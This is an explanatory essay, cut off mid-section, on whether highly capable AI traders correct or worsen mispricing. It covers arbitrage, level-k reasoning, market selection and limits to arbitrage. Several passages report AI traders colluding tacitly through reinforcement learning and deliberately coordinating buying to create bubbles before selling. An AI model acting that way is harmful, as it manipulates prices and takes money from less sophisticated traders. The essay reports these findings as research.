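# Market Efficiency When Highly Capable AI Traders Meet Less Sophisticated Ones

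## Prices, mispricing and what makes one trader more capable than another

Market efficiency is the degree to which prices reflect available information and so stay near what assets are worth. Economists have debated for decades how efficient real markets are, and part of the debate concerns the large differences in traders' knowledge and skill. Software has widened those differences. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes how high-frequency trading firms, whose programs act within microseconds, took over the posting of prices on most exchanges by the late 2000s. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are now entering finance as advisers and traders.

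What happens to market prices, and to ordinary traders' money, when some traders are far better than the rest at analysing data, reacting, predicting others and planning? Answering this requires definitions from economics and from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide.

### What an asset is worth

The fundamental value of an asset is what it is worth on the payments its owner can expect from it. Take a share that pays a dividend of 3 every year for ever, at a time when a bank account pays 5% interest. Someone who wants 3 a year from the bank has to deposit 60, because 5% of 60 is 3. The share offers the same income, so its fundamental value is also 60. The general rule is the dividend divided by the interest rate. (The rule leaves out risk. A buyer who worries about bad years would pay somewhat less.)

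Mispricing is the gap between an asset's market price and its fundamental value. If a share's fundamental value is 60, it is overpriced by 20 at a price of 80 and underpriced by 15 at a price of 45.

The figures of 3, 5% and 60 come from a laboratory market that Cars Hommes and colleagues ran with human participants in 2008. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models in place of the people. Six participants forecast the price over 50 periods, and their forecasts determine it: today's price is the average forecast for the next period plus the dividend of 3, all divided by 1.05. If all six forecast 60, the price is 63 / 1.05, or exactly 60. If all six forecast 100, the price is 103 / 1.05, or about 98. So when everyone makes the same mistaken forecast, the price lands very close to it and moves only slightly back towards 60 in any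 one period.

Experimenters often measure mispricing by relative deviation, the average gap between price and fundamental value as a proportion of that value. A relative deviation of 1 means that the price was on average double the fundamental value. The human groups of 2008 averaged 2.4, equivalent to a price a little above 200 for an asset worth 60. Nobody can calculate mispricing this precisely outside the laboratory, because future dividends are uncertain and traders disagree about them. Researchers have to judge real prices by indirect signs instead.

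### Arbitrage, short selling and orders

Arbitrage means buying what is underpriced and selling what is overpriced to profit when the gap closes. The buying pushes the low price up and the selling pushes the high price down, so arbitrage tends to shrink the mispricing that makes it profitable.

Selling an overpriced share is harder for someone who does not own one. A short seller borrows the share, sells it and later buys one back to return to the lender. If the price falls from 80 to 60 between the sale and the purchase, the short seller makes 20, minus the lender's fee and any dividend owed to the lender. If the price first climbs to 120, the short seller has a paper loss of 40 and may have to close the position before the price falls. A trader can therefore be right about fundamental value and still lose money. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage.

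On most exchanges traders meet through an order book, a running list of offers. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and it stays in the book until someone accepts it or its owner withdraws it. A market order accepts the best offer already in the book. Traders who post limit orders are liquidity providers, and traders who accept them are liquidity takers. Suppose the best offer to buy is 59.90 and the best offer to sell is 60.10. A taker who buys one share and immediately sells it loses the difference of 0.20, called the spread, to the providers. Providers need this income because some of the people who accept their offers know more than they do. A 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom, which Aldridge summarises, explains the spread as compensation for that risk.

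### Less sophisticated traders

Many orders come from noise traders, whose trades do not depend on information about fundamental value, such as a household that sells shares to pay for a roof. Noise traders give better-informed traders someone to trade with. In Albert Kyle's 1985 model, an informed trader can also hide orders among those of noise traders, because the people who set prices see only the total.

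A feedback trader buys after prices rise and sells after they fall. Such traders can move the price in the laboratory market, where participants forecast tomorrow's price before they know today's. Suppose the last two prices were 60 and 66, and all six participants expect the price to keep rising by 6 a day. They forecast 78 for tomorrow, and the formula then sets today's price at 81 / 1.05, or about 77, although the trend pointed only to 72. The rise has accelerated, which gives the forecasters good reason to think that their rule works.

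Another mistake is to ignore the information in a price. For example, an investor whose own research values a share at 60 might sell when the price reaches 75, without asking whether the buyers have learnt something. In *The Limits of AI Trading*, a theoretical model of people and AI programs in one market, Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) call such investors "cursed". They use their own information correctly but never learn from the price. A less sophisticated trader, then, is a person or program that reasons few steps ahead, ignores what prices reveal or follows simple rules.

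### Three yardsticks for a market

One might want three things from a market with very unequal traders: prices close to fundamental value, prices that people can learn from, and fair outcomes for the less sophisticated traders. These often occur together, but a market can have some without the others.

An asset is mispriced when its price differs from its fundamental value. Price informativeness is how much an observer can learn about fundamental value from the price. In the model of Dou and colleagues, the price is a constant, plus a multiple of fundamental value, plus a multiple of noise traders' demand. Informativeness rises with the weight on fundamental value and falls as noise trading becomes more erratic, but it does not depend on the constant. So if the price is always exactly 10 above value, the asset is always mispriced, but anyone who knows about the 10 can work out the value from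 the price.

The remaining measure is who gains and who loses money. Someone who pays 80 for a share worth 60 in effect gives the seller 20. This hurts less sophisticated traders only if they are the buyers, since a naive owner who sells at 80 gains. Even when every price is right, a person can lose steadily by trading too often and paying the spread each time.

Until 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange used frequent batch auctions, which collect orders over a few seconds and fill them together at one price. It then switched to continuous trading, in which orders can execute as they arrive. A 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, which Aldridge reports, found that the shares of small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more efficient, with little change in efficiency for the largest companies. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller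 stocks lost more than before, which measures of price efficiency alone would not show.

### Four kinds of advantage

A capable trader, human or AI, has a marked advantage in speed, analysis, planning or predicting other traders' behavior. These abilities can affect prices quite differently, so it isn't very useful to call AI traders "smarter".

One trader can be more capable than another by being faster. A limit order might offer shares at 60 when public news arrives that makes them worth 61. A faster trader can buy at 60 before the liquidity provider cancels the order, which is called sniping. Because the news is public, the price would have reached 61 a moment later anyway, so the sniper takes 1 per share from the provider and adds almost nothing to the accuracy of the price. Providers widen the spread to cover such losses, and investors ultimately pay for them, according to a 2015 analysis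 by Eric Budish and colleagues that Aldridge describes.

The laboratory market is an example of better analysis of public data. The human participants knew the dividend and the interest rate, yet five of their six groups produced bubbles, in which the price made a long climb far above 60 and then crashed. When Saxena and colleagues gave the same figures to 15 language models, three of them (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash) forecast 60 or very close to it throughout, and the price stayed at value. The calculation only requires dividing the dividend by the interest rate, but several of the other models produced bubbles as the people had.

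Predicting other traders is a separate skill, and it can make prices less stable. Saxena and colleagues also placed one Gemini-3-Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that follows trends. Gemini-3-Flash started with a forecast of 60, found that it earned little, and began to predict the others' forecasts instead. It ended up earning more than they did, and the price swung more widely. When Gemini-3-Flash had traded only with copies of itself, the price had stayed at exactly 60. Earnings in this experiment depend on forecast accuracy, so the result is better evidence of who predicts best than of who would take money from whom in a real market.

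A trader that plans ahead can accept a poor trade now to make a better one later. Goldstein (2026), in a presentation for the European Central Bank's forum on central banking, described simulations in which AI speculators learn to steer the price to their advantage. They buy aggressively together until a bubble forms, then sell together, and the price drops as in a crash. Such traders may know the fundamental value and still move the price away from it.

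### The guessing game, level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market in 1936 to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Each reader tries to predict what the others will pick, knowing that the others are doing the same, and so on. Economists study this kind of reasoning with a game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

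A player who thinks the others choose at random expects an average of 50 and guesses two-thirds of that, about 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason like this guesses 22. Further steps of the same reasoning give 15, then 10, and so on towards 0. The game's equilibrium is for everybody to choose 0, because nobody can then do better by changing their own number.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people play the two-thirds version in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of about $13. In the first round, no one picked the equilibrium guess of 0. The average guess was about 37, and almost half the guesses were near 33 or 22. The best guess would have been about 25, so anyone who had reasoned all the way to the equilibrium would have lost to somebody who thought only two steps ahead. Guesses fell when the groups played again, and by the fourth round the median was 10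 or lower in every group. Nagel saw no sign that the players had begun to reason more deeply, since two steps from the previous round's average remained the most common depth.

Level-k reasoning is a model of this pattern. A level-0 player does not think about the other players. A level-k player assumes that everyone else reasons at level k-1 and chooses the best response to that. In the guessing game, starting from level 0, the choices are 50, 33, 22, 15 and so on.

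*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) proposes a related model in which each player responds to a mixture of all lower levels, in their true relative proportions, and overlooks only players who think as many steps ahead or more. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of about 1.5 steps of thinking fits the results of many games. With that average, there are three one-step players for every two who choose at random. A two-step player therefore expects an average guess of 40 and picks about 27, while a level-2 player would pick 22. Deeper thinkers guess lower, but even the deepest settle at about 22. They have a nearly correct picture of the other players, whereas a level-10 player, who believes that everyone else is at level 9, has a less accurate picture than a level-2 player does.

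Language models can reason more deeply than this. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), larger models guess lower, and beyond some size they reason towards the equilibrium and away from what people choose, which would be a poor way to win against people. But in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025), 21 of 28 models changed their guess depending on the opponent. Their typical guess was 20 when told they faced people and 0 when told they faced other AI models. A guess of 20 is sensible against people, whose guesses average between 20 and 35 in most experiments, because two-thirds of that is 13 to 23.

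The models may have read about the game in decades of published research. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, therefore devised one new game, altered three familiar ones, and tested four recent models at up to ten levels of reasoning. When the opponent's level was described to them, three of the models chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game, and the fourth usually stopped one level short. When they had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves, they still did well in one game but were right less than 3% of the time in another. Traders face this harder task, because nobody tells them how many levels deep other traders are reasoning.

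Dou and colleagues apply level-k reasoning to a market. Their level-0 investor ignores what the price reveals. A level-1 investor learns from the price, assuming that other investors do not. A level-2 investor assumes that the more sophisticated of the others are at level 1, and so on. This may not describe real people well. In *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) found that level-k models predict behaviour well when all players see the same information and gain mainly from matching one another. When players held private information, as traders usually do, very few behaved as the models predict.

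### Q-learning

Many studies of AI trading use programs much simpler than language models. One common method is Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program scores each action by the profit it has brought and comes to favour the best-scoring ones. In the usual version, described in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), the program keeps a table with one score for every possible action in every possible situation. After each trade it updates the score of the action it took. In the simplest case, with a single situation, the new score is (1 − α) × the old score + α × (the profit just made + ρ × the best score in the table), where α sets how fast the program learns and ρ sets how much weight it gives to later profits. With α at 0.1 and ρ at 0, an action with a score of 10 that has just earned 20 moves up to 11. The program usually picks a high-scoring action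 but occasionally tries another, because it cannot learn about trades it never makes. It learns slowly, since each trade changes only one entry in what may be a very large table. It has no concept of dividends or of other traders' thinking, which affect its scores only through the profits its actions earn.

### Three views of what capable traders do

On one view, capable traders correct mispricing. When a share worth 60 trades at 80, they sell it and the price falls. Saxena and colleagues note that some earlier experiments with language models suggested this.

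Others expect capable traders to leave mispricing in place or enlarge it, because doing so can be more profitable. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated informed speculators that used reinforcement learning. The speculators came to earn more than they would have under competition, without any agreement or communication, and the market became less efficient.

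A third view is that AI traders have a smaller advantage than people expect. In *The Limits of AI Trading*, Dou and colleagues conclude that programs that learn only from prices never beat the most sophisticated people and earn smaller profits as more of these programs adopt the same strategy.

Much of the disagreement is about two questions. The first is whether a capable trader earns more by trading against the errors of less sophisticated traders, which game theorists call strategic substitutes, or by trading with them, which they call strategic complements. The second is whether several capable traders in the same market compete with one another or learn to trade less aggressively.

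## The case that capable traders correct prices

The argument that skilled traders keep prices close to fundamental value is much older than AI. Milton Friedman made a version of it about currency speculation in 1953. Suppose a currency's long-run value is 60, but ordinary buying and selling takes its price down to 50 in some months and up to 70 in others. A speculator profits by buying at 50 and selling at 70, which makes the swings smaller. A speculator who made the swings bigger would have to sell at 50 and buy at 70, losing 20 each time. Friedman concluded that calling speculation destabilising is "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money". *Price Destabilizing Speculation* (Hart and Kreps, 1986) quotes this sentence and disputes it. In its model, rational speculators buy when a price is likely to rise, which may not be when it is low.

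Eugene Fama applied similar reasoning to shares in 1965. Sophisticated traders can recognise when a share's price starts to rise above its fundamental value, and they profit by selling it. If there are enough of them, Fama argued, their selling may stop bubbles from forming.

Fama's argument depends on how much money the sophisticated traders have. A year earlier, Paul Cootner had explained why they should end up with plenty of it. Traders who forecast better than average grow richer, so their forecasts have more influence on the price, which moves closer to the true value. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call this the market selection hypothesis. People often credit it to Friedman, but Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006) says this is wrong. In 1953 Friedman wrote about natural selection among firms, arguing that those that fail to maximise profits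 lose resources and survive only if somebody adds more from outside.

### Two traders betting on a coin

A small example based on Blume and Easley's model shows how selection works. Two traders repeatedly bet on a fair coin. A heads ticket pays 1 if the coin lands heads, and a tails ticket pays 1 if it lands tails, so each has a fundamental value of 0.50. The accurate trader believes the probability of heads is 0.5, while the mistaken trader believes it is 0.6. Both start with 100 and want their wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run. The best way to do this is to follow the Kelly rule, which means spending a share of one's wealth on heads tickets equal to the probability one gives to heads, and the rest on tails tickets.

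In this market, the price of a heads ticket is the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth. With equal wealth it is 0.55, and a tails ticket costs 0.45. The mistaken trader spends 60 on heads and 40 on tails, which buys about 109 heads tickets and 89 tails tickets. The accurate trader spends 50 on each and gets about 91 heads tickets and 111 tails tickets, so the mistaken trader is ahead after heads and the accurate trader is ahead after tails.

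Each head multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the mistaken trader's by 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83, and each tail multiplies it by 0.5 / 0.4, or 1.25. One head and one tail together multiply it by about 1.04, so the accurate trader gains roughly 4% on the mistaken one every two rounds. On average, the accurate trader is ten times as rich as the mistaken one after about 113 rounds. The price of a heads ticket is then (10 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.6) / 11, or about 0.51.

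Mispricing has fallen from 0.05 to 0.01, and the mistaken trader's wealth from 100 to about 18. Prices improve in this model because less sophisticated traders lose their money. But someone who arrives late and buys a single heads ticket pays 0.51 instead of 0.55, so accurate prices help people who trade rarely.

The accurate trader knows from the beginning that the coin is fair, but doesn't correct the price at once. That would require spending 40 on heads and 60 on tails, the reverse of what the mistaken trader spends. Both tickets would then cost exactly what they are worth, so the accurate trader would take a risk for no expected profit. Fama's argument therefore needs selection, because knowledge affects the price only in proportion to the money that a trader is willing to risk on it.

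Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible outcome. They proved that if the traders are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs survive and those with persistently inaccurate ones vanish, whatever their attitudes to risk.

### What AI adds to the argument

Fama's argument depends on there being enough traders who can recognise mispricing. Cheap software could add many more, since some language models already price the asset in the laboratory market at its value of 60. Faster reactions would also correct wrong prices sooner.

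AI that makes research cheaper should also make selection more likely to favour informed traders. Suppose the accurate trader has to pay for research in every round to know that the coin is fair. Accurate beliefs are worth about 2% of wealth per round in this market, so the accurate trader steadily falls behind the mistaken one if the research costs 3%, but wins if it costs 1%. Blume and Easley report a related 2005 result by Emanuela Sciubba, in which uninformed traders did not vanish when informed traders had to pay for information that prices already partly revealed.

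However, cheap information does not guarantee more efficient prices. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (Pastushkov, 2024) simulated 100 traders who learned by trial and error whether to buy a perfect forecast of an asset's next payoff and how much of their wealth to invest. Compared with traders who could not choose how much to invest, they left prices less efficient when the forecast was cheap but could make prices more efficient when it was expensive. So the benefits of cheap analysis may depend on whether capable traders use it aggressively.

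AI traders may also learn faster. Bayesian learners start with several possible models of the world and shift their belief towards those that predict well. Blume and Easley show that a Bayesian who has more unknown quantities to estimate learns more slowly, and that this alone is enough to make them lose nearly everything in the long run. In a market like the coin market, a trader who estimates two unnecessary quantities falls behind, and the gap in relative wealth grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Both traders eventually learn the truth, so the price ends up correct even though the slower learner loses. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) extends the analysis to learning algorithms from computer science and concludes that differences in learning speed lead to differences in wealth over any horizon, not only in the very long run.

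Selection also makes the price only as accurate as the best trader. Suppose one trader believes a fair coin has a 0.4 probability of landing heads and another believes 0.62. With equal wealth, their errors nearly cancel and the price is 0.51. But 0.4 is slightly closer to the truth, so the first trader gradually gains wealth and the price drifts to 0.4. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that selecting the most accurate trader destroys the accuracy that comes from balancing opposite biases. As a remedy, it proposes a market where some traders partly follow the consensus. If a single AI system, or many copies of it, held most of the wealth, prices would reflect its mistakes, and no other trader would be rich enough to offset them.

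### Selection can take decades

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, agrees that investors with incorrect beliefs cannot survive forever if everyone has the same preferences. But when he gave his model realistic numbers, the process of eliminating them was "excessively slow".

In the coin example, if we change the mistaken trader's estimate of the probability of heads from 0.6 to 0.51, the accurate trader needs about 11,500 rounds to become ten times as rich. At one round per trading day, building that lead takes about 46 years when the error is 0.01, compared with about five months when it is 0.1. Even with the larger error, the mistaken trader is still ahead by luck after 113 rounds about 13% of the time.

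A defender can fairly reply that small errors hardly matter for coins, since a belief of 0.51 moves the price of a ticket by a cent at most, but small errors can matter a lot for shares. If a dividend of 3 grows every year, the share's fundamental value is the dividend divided by the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. At an interest rate of 5%, expected growth of 2% gives a value of 100, and expected growth of 3% gives 150. Yan's investors make mistakes about growth, so even small mistakes can produce large mispricing.

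AI can't do much about delays caused by waiting for data. Software can trade in microseconds, but it takes years of data to show whether an economy grows at 2% or 3%, and the answer may change in the meantime. Andrew Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis treats this as normal in finance. He argues in Nautilus' *To Become a Better Investor, Think Like Darwin* that markets are efficient when the environment is stable and selection has a long time to operate.

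### Losing traders can still move prices

Traders may still influence prices after market selection has taken nearly all their wealth. In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003) modelled a market with one rational trader and one who is wrong about how fast a company's dividend grows. In one of their examples, the dividend grows by 12% per period on average, but the irrational trader expects it to shrink by about 1%. After 100 of the market's 400 periods, the rational trader almost certainly holds practically all the wealth. Yet over a wide range of outcomes, the share price is still about five times as volatile as it would be if both traders were rational.

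This happens because the pessimist spends their remaining money on bets that pay out in a disaster. Few others want these bets, so a little money has a large effect on their prices. Traders need money most in a disaster, so the share's price depends heavily on how they value money then, and the pessimist's bets affect the share too. In the coin market, every ticket pays out at the end of the round, and there are no distant disasters to bet on.

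Blume and Easley respond that Kogan and colleagues, like Yan, assume an economy with no limit on its size. In Blume and Easley's model, total resources stay within fixed bounds. If there is also no risk to the economy as a whole, prices come to match the beliefs of whoever holds nearly all the wealth. This difference explains why the models disagree, but real economies grow and have recessions, so it is hard to dismiss Kogan and colleagues' result on these grounds.

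### When mistaken traders win

A mistaken trader can end up richer than an accurate one by saving more. Suppose the accurate trader in the coin market spends 5% of their wealth on living costs each round and the mistaken trader spends 2%. Relative to the accurate trader, the mistaken trader gains about 3% per round by saving more and loses about 2% by betting badly, so they eventually hold nearly all the wealth and the price goes to 0.6. Yan found that even slight differences in preferences can let an irrational investor dominate a market.

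Selection can also fail when markets are incomplete, because accurate traders may have no way to bet against a mistake. Blume and Easley built an example in which two people save by buying the same asset. One knows that it doubles their money each period, and the other wrongly expects it to triple. The optimist therefore saves more and grows richer. The accurate trader has half of their combined wealth at the first date, 40% at the second and less than 3% by the tenth. Blume and Easley admit that the numbers are contrived, but the problem is practical, since investors often can't sell short what they think is overpriced. In a more complicated version, adding a security that lets the two bet against each other restores the usual result.

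Less rational traders can also survive because of how the two types affect each other's profits. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) models a market in which trading behaviours spread or shrink depending on how well they perform. When the types complement each other and differ moderately in the frictions they face, the market settles on one fixed mix of rational and less rational traders, whatever the starting mix. When they work against each other, that same mix becomes a tipping point, and which type takes over depends on the starting shares. According to the paper, less rational behaviour persists even in markets that algorithmic traders dominate.

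### Do noise traders die out?

J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in 1990 and 1991 that noise traders may survive because they take more risk, which can earn them higher expected returns. Blume and Easley answer that survival does not depend on expected returns. For example, a gamble with equal chances of gaining 60% and losing 50% has an expected return of 5%, but one gain and one loss turn $100 into $80. After 100 gambles, the expected wealth of someone who started with $100 is over $13,000 because a few people get very lucky, while the typical person has less than a cent left.

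De Long and colleagues accepted that each noise trader's share of wealth would probably shrink, but argued that the lucky few could grow fast enough to raise the whole group's share. Blume and Easley call this a misuse of the law of large numbers, because the argument works only with infinitely many traders. In any finite group, even the lucky traders' shares eventually shrink away. Blume and Easley are right about the very long run, but with millions of traders the lucky ones could matter for a very long time before then.

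Friedman's remark about firms raises a bigger problem for the selection argument. A losing firm can stay in business if somebody keeps adding resources from outside, as ordinarily happens in a stock market. Households invest money they earned by working, so a saver who loses half of this year's investment can invest again next year, and new savers replace those who give up. In the model De Long and colleagues published in 1990, a fixed supply of noise traders enters the market in each generation and influences prices. Blume and Easley correctly object that a model with a fixed supply can't tell us whether noise traders survive, but if new ones keep arriving, prices can stay wrong even though each noise trader eventually loses.

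## The case that capable traders leave mispricing in place or enlarge it

If new noise traders keep arriving, somebody has to bet against each new mistake, and a capable trader may have good reasons not to. The price could move further from fundamental value before it recovers, and the trader could run out of money while waiting. The trader may also profit more by going along with a mistake for a while and then selling to the people making it.

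### The risk that a wrong price gets worse

Anyone who buys an underpriced share takes the risk that the company will do badly. Arbitrageurs also face noise trader risk, the danger that other people's mistakes will push the price further from the share's value before it corrects. A short seller faces this risk when an overpriced share climbs further, and so does a buyer who needs the money back before an underpriced share recovers.

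*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) models a market in which the only risk comes from noise traders' unpredictable errors. Two assets pay the same fixed dividend forever, so both have a fundamental value of 1. The first always sells for 1, because anybody can exchange it for goods at that rate. The second exists in a fixed quantity, and its price depends on what traders will pay. Traders buy when they are young and sell to the next generation when they are old. Sophisticated traders correctly judge how likely each possible future price is, while each generation of noise traders misjudges the expected next price by an unpredictable amount.

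If noise traders are right on average, the average price of the second asset is 1 − 2γσ² / r, where r is the dividend, γ measures how much traders dislike risk, and σ² is the variance of the price, which comes entirely from noise traders' changing opinions. With a dividend of 0.05, a γ of 1, and a market where half the traders are noise traders whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the price has a standard deviation of about 0.048 and averages about 0.91, or 9% less than the price of an identical asset. The sophisticated traders know the asset is underpriced, but they will have to sell it to people whose opinions nobody can predict, so they buy only a limited amount and want a discount.

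Better analysis would not close this gap between price and value, because the sophisticated traders already know what the asset is worth. De Long and colleagues apply the idea to closed-end funds, which issue a fixed number of shares and invest the proceeds. Investors who want to leave must sell their shares to someone else. Anyone can add up the value of what such a fund owns, yet its shares often trade for less than that total.

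The argument depends on noise traders making the same mistake at the same time. If their mistakes about different small companies are unrelated, an arbitrageur can spread money across many of those companies, and the risks largely cancel out. Software that follows thousands of shares at once should be good at this, but it can't diversify away a wave of pessimism about the whole market.

This kind of mispricing hurts only people who have to sell in a bad year. A household that pays 0.91 for the second asset and keeps it earns about 5.5% a year instead of 5%.

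### Borrowed money and impatient investors

In De Long and colleagues' model, traders sell early because they grow old. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives a reason that fits professional traders better: most of them invest other people's money.

Suppose a fund has 80 from its investors, borrows another 80, and buys two units of an asset at 80 each. The asset is worth 100. If the price goes straight to 100, the fund sells for 200, repays the loan and has 120, a gain of 50%.

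But suppose the price first falls to 60. The two units are now worth 120 and the fund still owes 80, so its own money has halved to 40. If the lender limits the debt to half the value of the holdings, the fund has to sell two-thirds of a unit and repay 40. Its investors, who see only that they have lost half their money, then ask for half of what remains. To pay them 20 and stay within the lender's limit, the fund sells another two-thirds of a unit.

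When the price reaches 100, the fund's remaining two-thirds of a unit is worth about 67, and the fund owes 20. Including the 20 that investors withdrew earlier, they end up with about 67 of their original 80, a 17% loss even though the fund was right about the asset. The fund also had to sell when buying was most attractive, since a unit bought at 60 gains 67% when the price reaches 100, while a unit bought at 80 gains only 25%.

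In Shleifer and Vishny's model, these sales affect the price. An asset is worth 1, and noise traders will learn this in the third period. Until then, the price equals 1, minus the noise traders' pessimism, plus the money that arbitrageurs put in. In one example, pessimism of 0.30 and arbitrage money of 0.20 give a first-period price of 0.90. Pessimism may then deepen to 0.40. The arbitrageurs' loss and their investors' withdrawals leave them with about 0.16, and the second-period price falls to 0.76. It would have been 0.80 if they still had 0.20. The arbitrageurs own slightly fewer units at 0.76 than they did at 0.90. From there, each further 0.01 of pessimism lowers the price by about 0.014.

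When the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35%, the prospect of such losses also leads arbitrageurs to keep some cash in reserve at the start. When the chance is 50%, they invest about 0.17 in the first period, so the price is 0.87 instead of 0.90.

None of this contradicts Friedman's claim that speculators who destabilise prices lose money. Without arbitrageurs, the second-period price in the example would be 0.60, so even weakened arbitrageurs reduce the mispricing, and on average they make money. But they reduce it least when it is largest.

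The investors in this model don't know how the fund trades, partly because managers keep their strategies secret from imitators, so they can't tell whether a loss came from bad luck or lack of skill. Given that uncertainty, it is reasonable for them to withdraw money after a loss.

Shleifer and Vishny argue that a fund may sell even when its investors are slow to leave or, as in some funds, can't withdraw for one to three years. Lenders don't wait, and managers may sell voluntarily because they fear withdrawals later. Shleifer and Vishny also think that after a very large shock there are usually too few traders with money of their own to step in when others have to sell, because most have already bet on a recovery and lost money too.

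Impatient investors do not always make a market less efficient. If a price recovers gradually, arbitrageurs' early gains attract new money, which they can use to speed up the rest of the recovery. But impatient investors are clearly harmful when a bad mispricing gets worse.

### Buying because others will follow

Keynes wrote in 1936 that long-term investors run greater risks than people who try to "guess better than the crowd how the crowd will behave". De Long and three colleagues quote this at the start of their 1990 paper on noise trader risk. In a *Journal of Finance* paper that year, they showed how informed traders who guess what the crowd will do can push a price too high.

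*Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?* (Arnold and Brunner, 2012) restates and extends that model. The example below uses their version. An asset has an expected payoff of 60. On day 1, informed speculators learn good news that raises the expected payoff to 70. Other investors who trade on value hear the news on day 2. Feedback traders also act on day 2, and buy if the price rose on day 1. The asset pays off on day 3, and the exact amount is uncertain until then.

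Without the speculators, the price stays at 60 on day 1, so the feedback traders have no rise to follow. On day 2 the news becomes known and the price goes to the correct level of 70.

When the speculators are present, the price has to rise on day 1, because they know the asset is worth more than 60. They also know feedback traders will buy on day 2 in proportion to this rise and push the price above 70. As long as the day 1 price is below the day 2 price, buying on day 1 and selling on day 2 earns a certain profit, so the speculators keep buying until the two prices are equal.

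The price on both days is then 60 + (1 + β / (α − β)) × the value of the news. Here β is the number of units feedback traders buy for each 1 the price has risen, and α is the number value-based investors sell for each 1 by which the price exceeds the expected payoff. If β is half of α, β / (α − β) is 1. News worth 10 therefore raises the price by 20, to 80, and the asset is overpriced by 10.

We can check this with an α of 2 and a β of 1. At a price of 80, feedback traders want 20 units because the price has risen by 20. Value-based investors, who now include the speculators, sell 2 units for each 1 that the price is above 70. They therefore sell 20 units, so the market clears. At a price of 75, feedback traders would want 15 units and value-based investors would sell only 10, so the price would have to rise.

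The buyers pay 80 for an asset with an expected payoff of 70. The value-based investors don't sell more at that price because the payoff is uncertain and they could lose on a short sale. In effect, the extra 10 pays them for taking that risk. Arnold and Brunner discuss a 2006 argument by Mark Loewenstein and Gregory Willard that such a premium should not automatically count as a bubble.

Those buyers are the feedback traders, who can expect to lose 10 on each of their 20 units. The speculators collect only part of this. Competition among them on day 1 removes any profit from buying early, so their profit comes from selling short at 80 on day 2. The slower value-based investors do equally well, because they sold to the speculators at 80 on day 1, when they still thought the asset was worth 60. Traders who learn the news late can therefore still gain if they sell as the price rises instead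 of buying.

The speculators also make the price more informative. Without them, the price on day 1 is 60 whatever the news is. With them, an observer who sees a price of 80 and knows that the price moves by twice the value of the news can work out that the asset is worth 70. But by day 2, the speculators have also created a mispricing that would not otherwise have existed.

The number of speculators does not appear in the formula because buying on day 1 and selling on day 2 carries no risk in this version, so a few speculators are willing to trade as much as many would. But Arnold and Brunner find that when two pieces of news arrive at different times, the reaction to the first is moderate if informed speculators are rare or common, and far larger at some share in between. If real markets behave like this, a gradual spread of AI traders could make prices less accurate before it makes them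 more accurate.

The price can also become less informative when there are two pieces of news. If the first is good, the price may still fall, which would mislead anyone who took the fall as bad news. Speculators expect to earn most in the final period if the second piece is also good, so they sell short after the first to protect themselves in case the second is bad.

AI is likely to help predict what less sophisticated traders will do next, for example by reading millions of social media posts. Arnold and Russ (2024) studied a market in which everyone receives a public signal about future noise trading, and found that a more precise signal can make today's price less efficient. Suppose a share is worth 60 and noise traders will probably push it to 80 tomorrow. A trader who knows this will pay 75 today, so the price reflects tomorrow's mistake as well as today's. In Goldstein's simulations,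 AI speculators learn to start the bubble themselves.

### Riding a bubble until others sell

A capable trader can also profit from a bubble that others started. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) asked why skilled traders would hold an asset they know is overpriced when together they have enough money to bring the price down.

"Bubbles and Crashes" (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models a share price that grows quickly because enthusiasts believe in a "new economy". At first the growth is justified, but from some unknown date the price exceeds fundamental value. Arbitrageurs notice one after another, and none knows how many others noticed earlier. The enthusiasts can absorb only a limited number of shares, so the price crashes once a certain proportion of the arbitrageurs has sold. If too few ever sell, the bubble bursts by itself when it reaches a maximum size.

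An arbitrageur has to weigh the growth missed by selling too early against the loss from still holding when the price crashes. The best time to sell is when the chance of a crash, multiplied by the share of the price that would disappear, equals the extra growth from waiting. For example, if the price is growing 2% a month faster than money in the bank and a crash would cut it by 25%, the arbitrageur gains on average by holding as long as the chance of a crash in the next month is below 8%.

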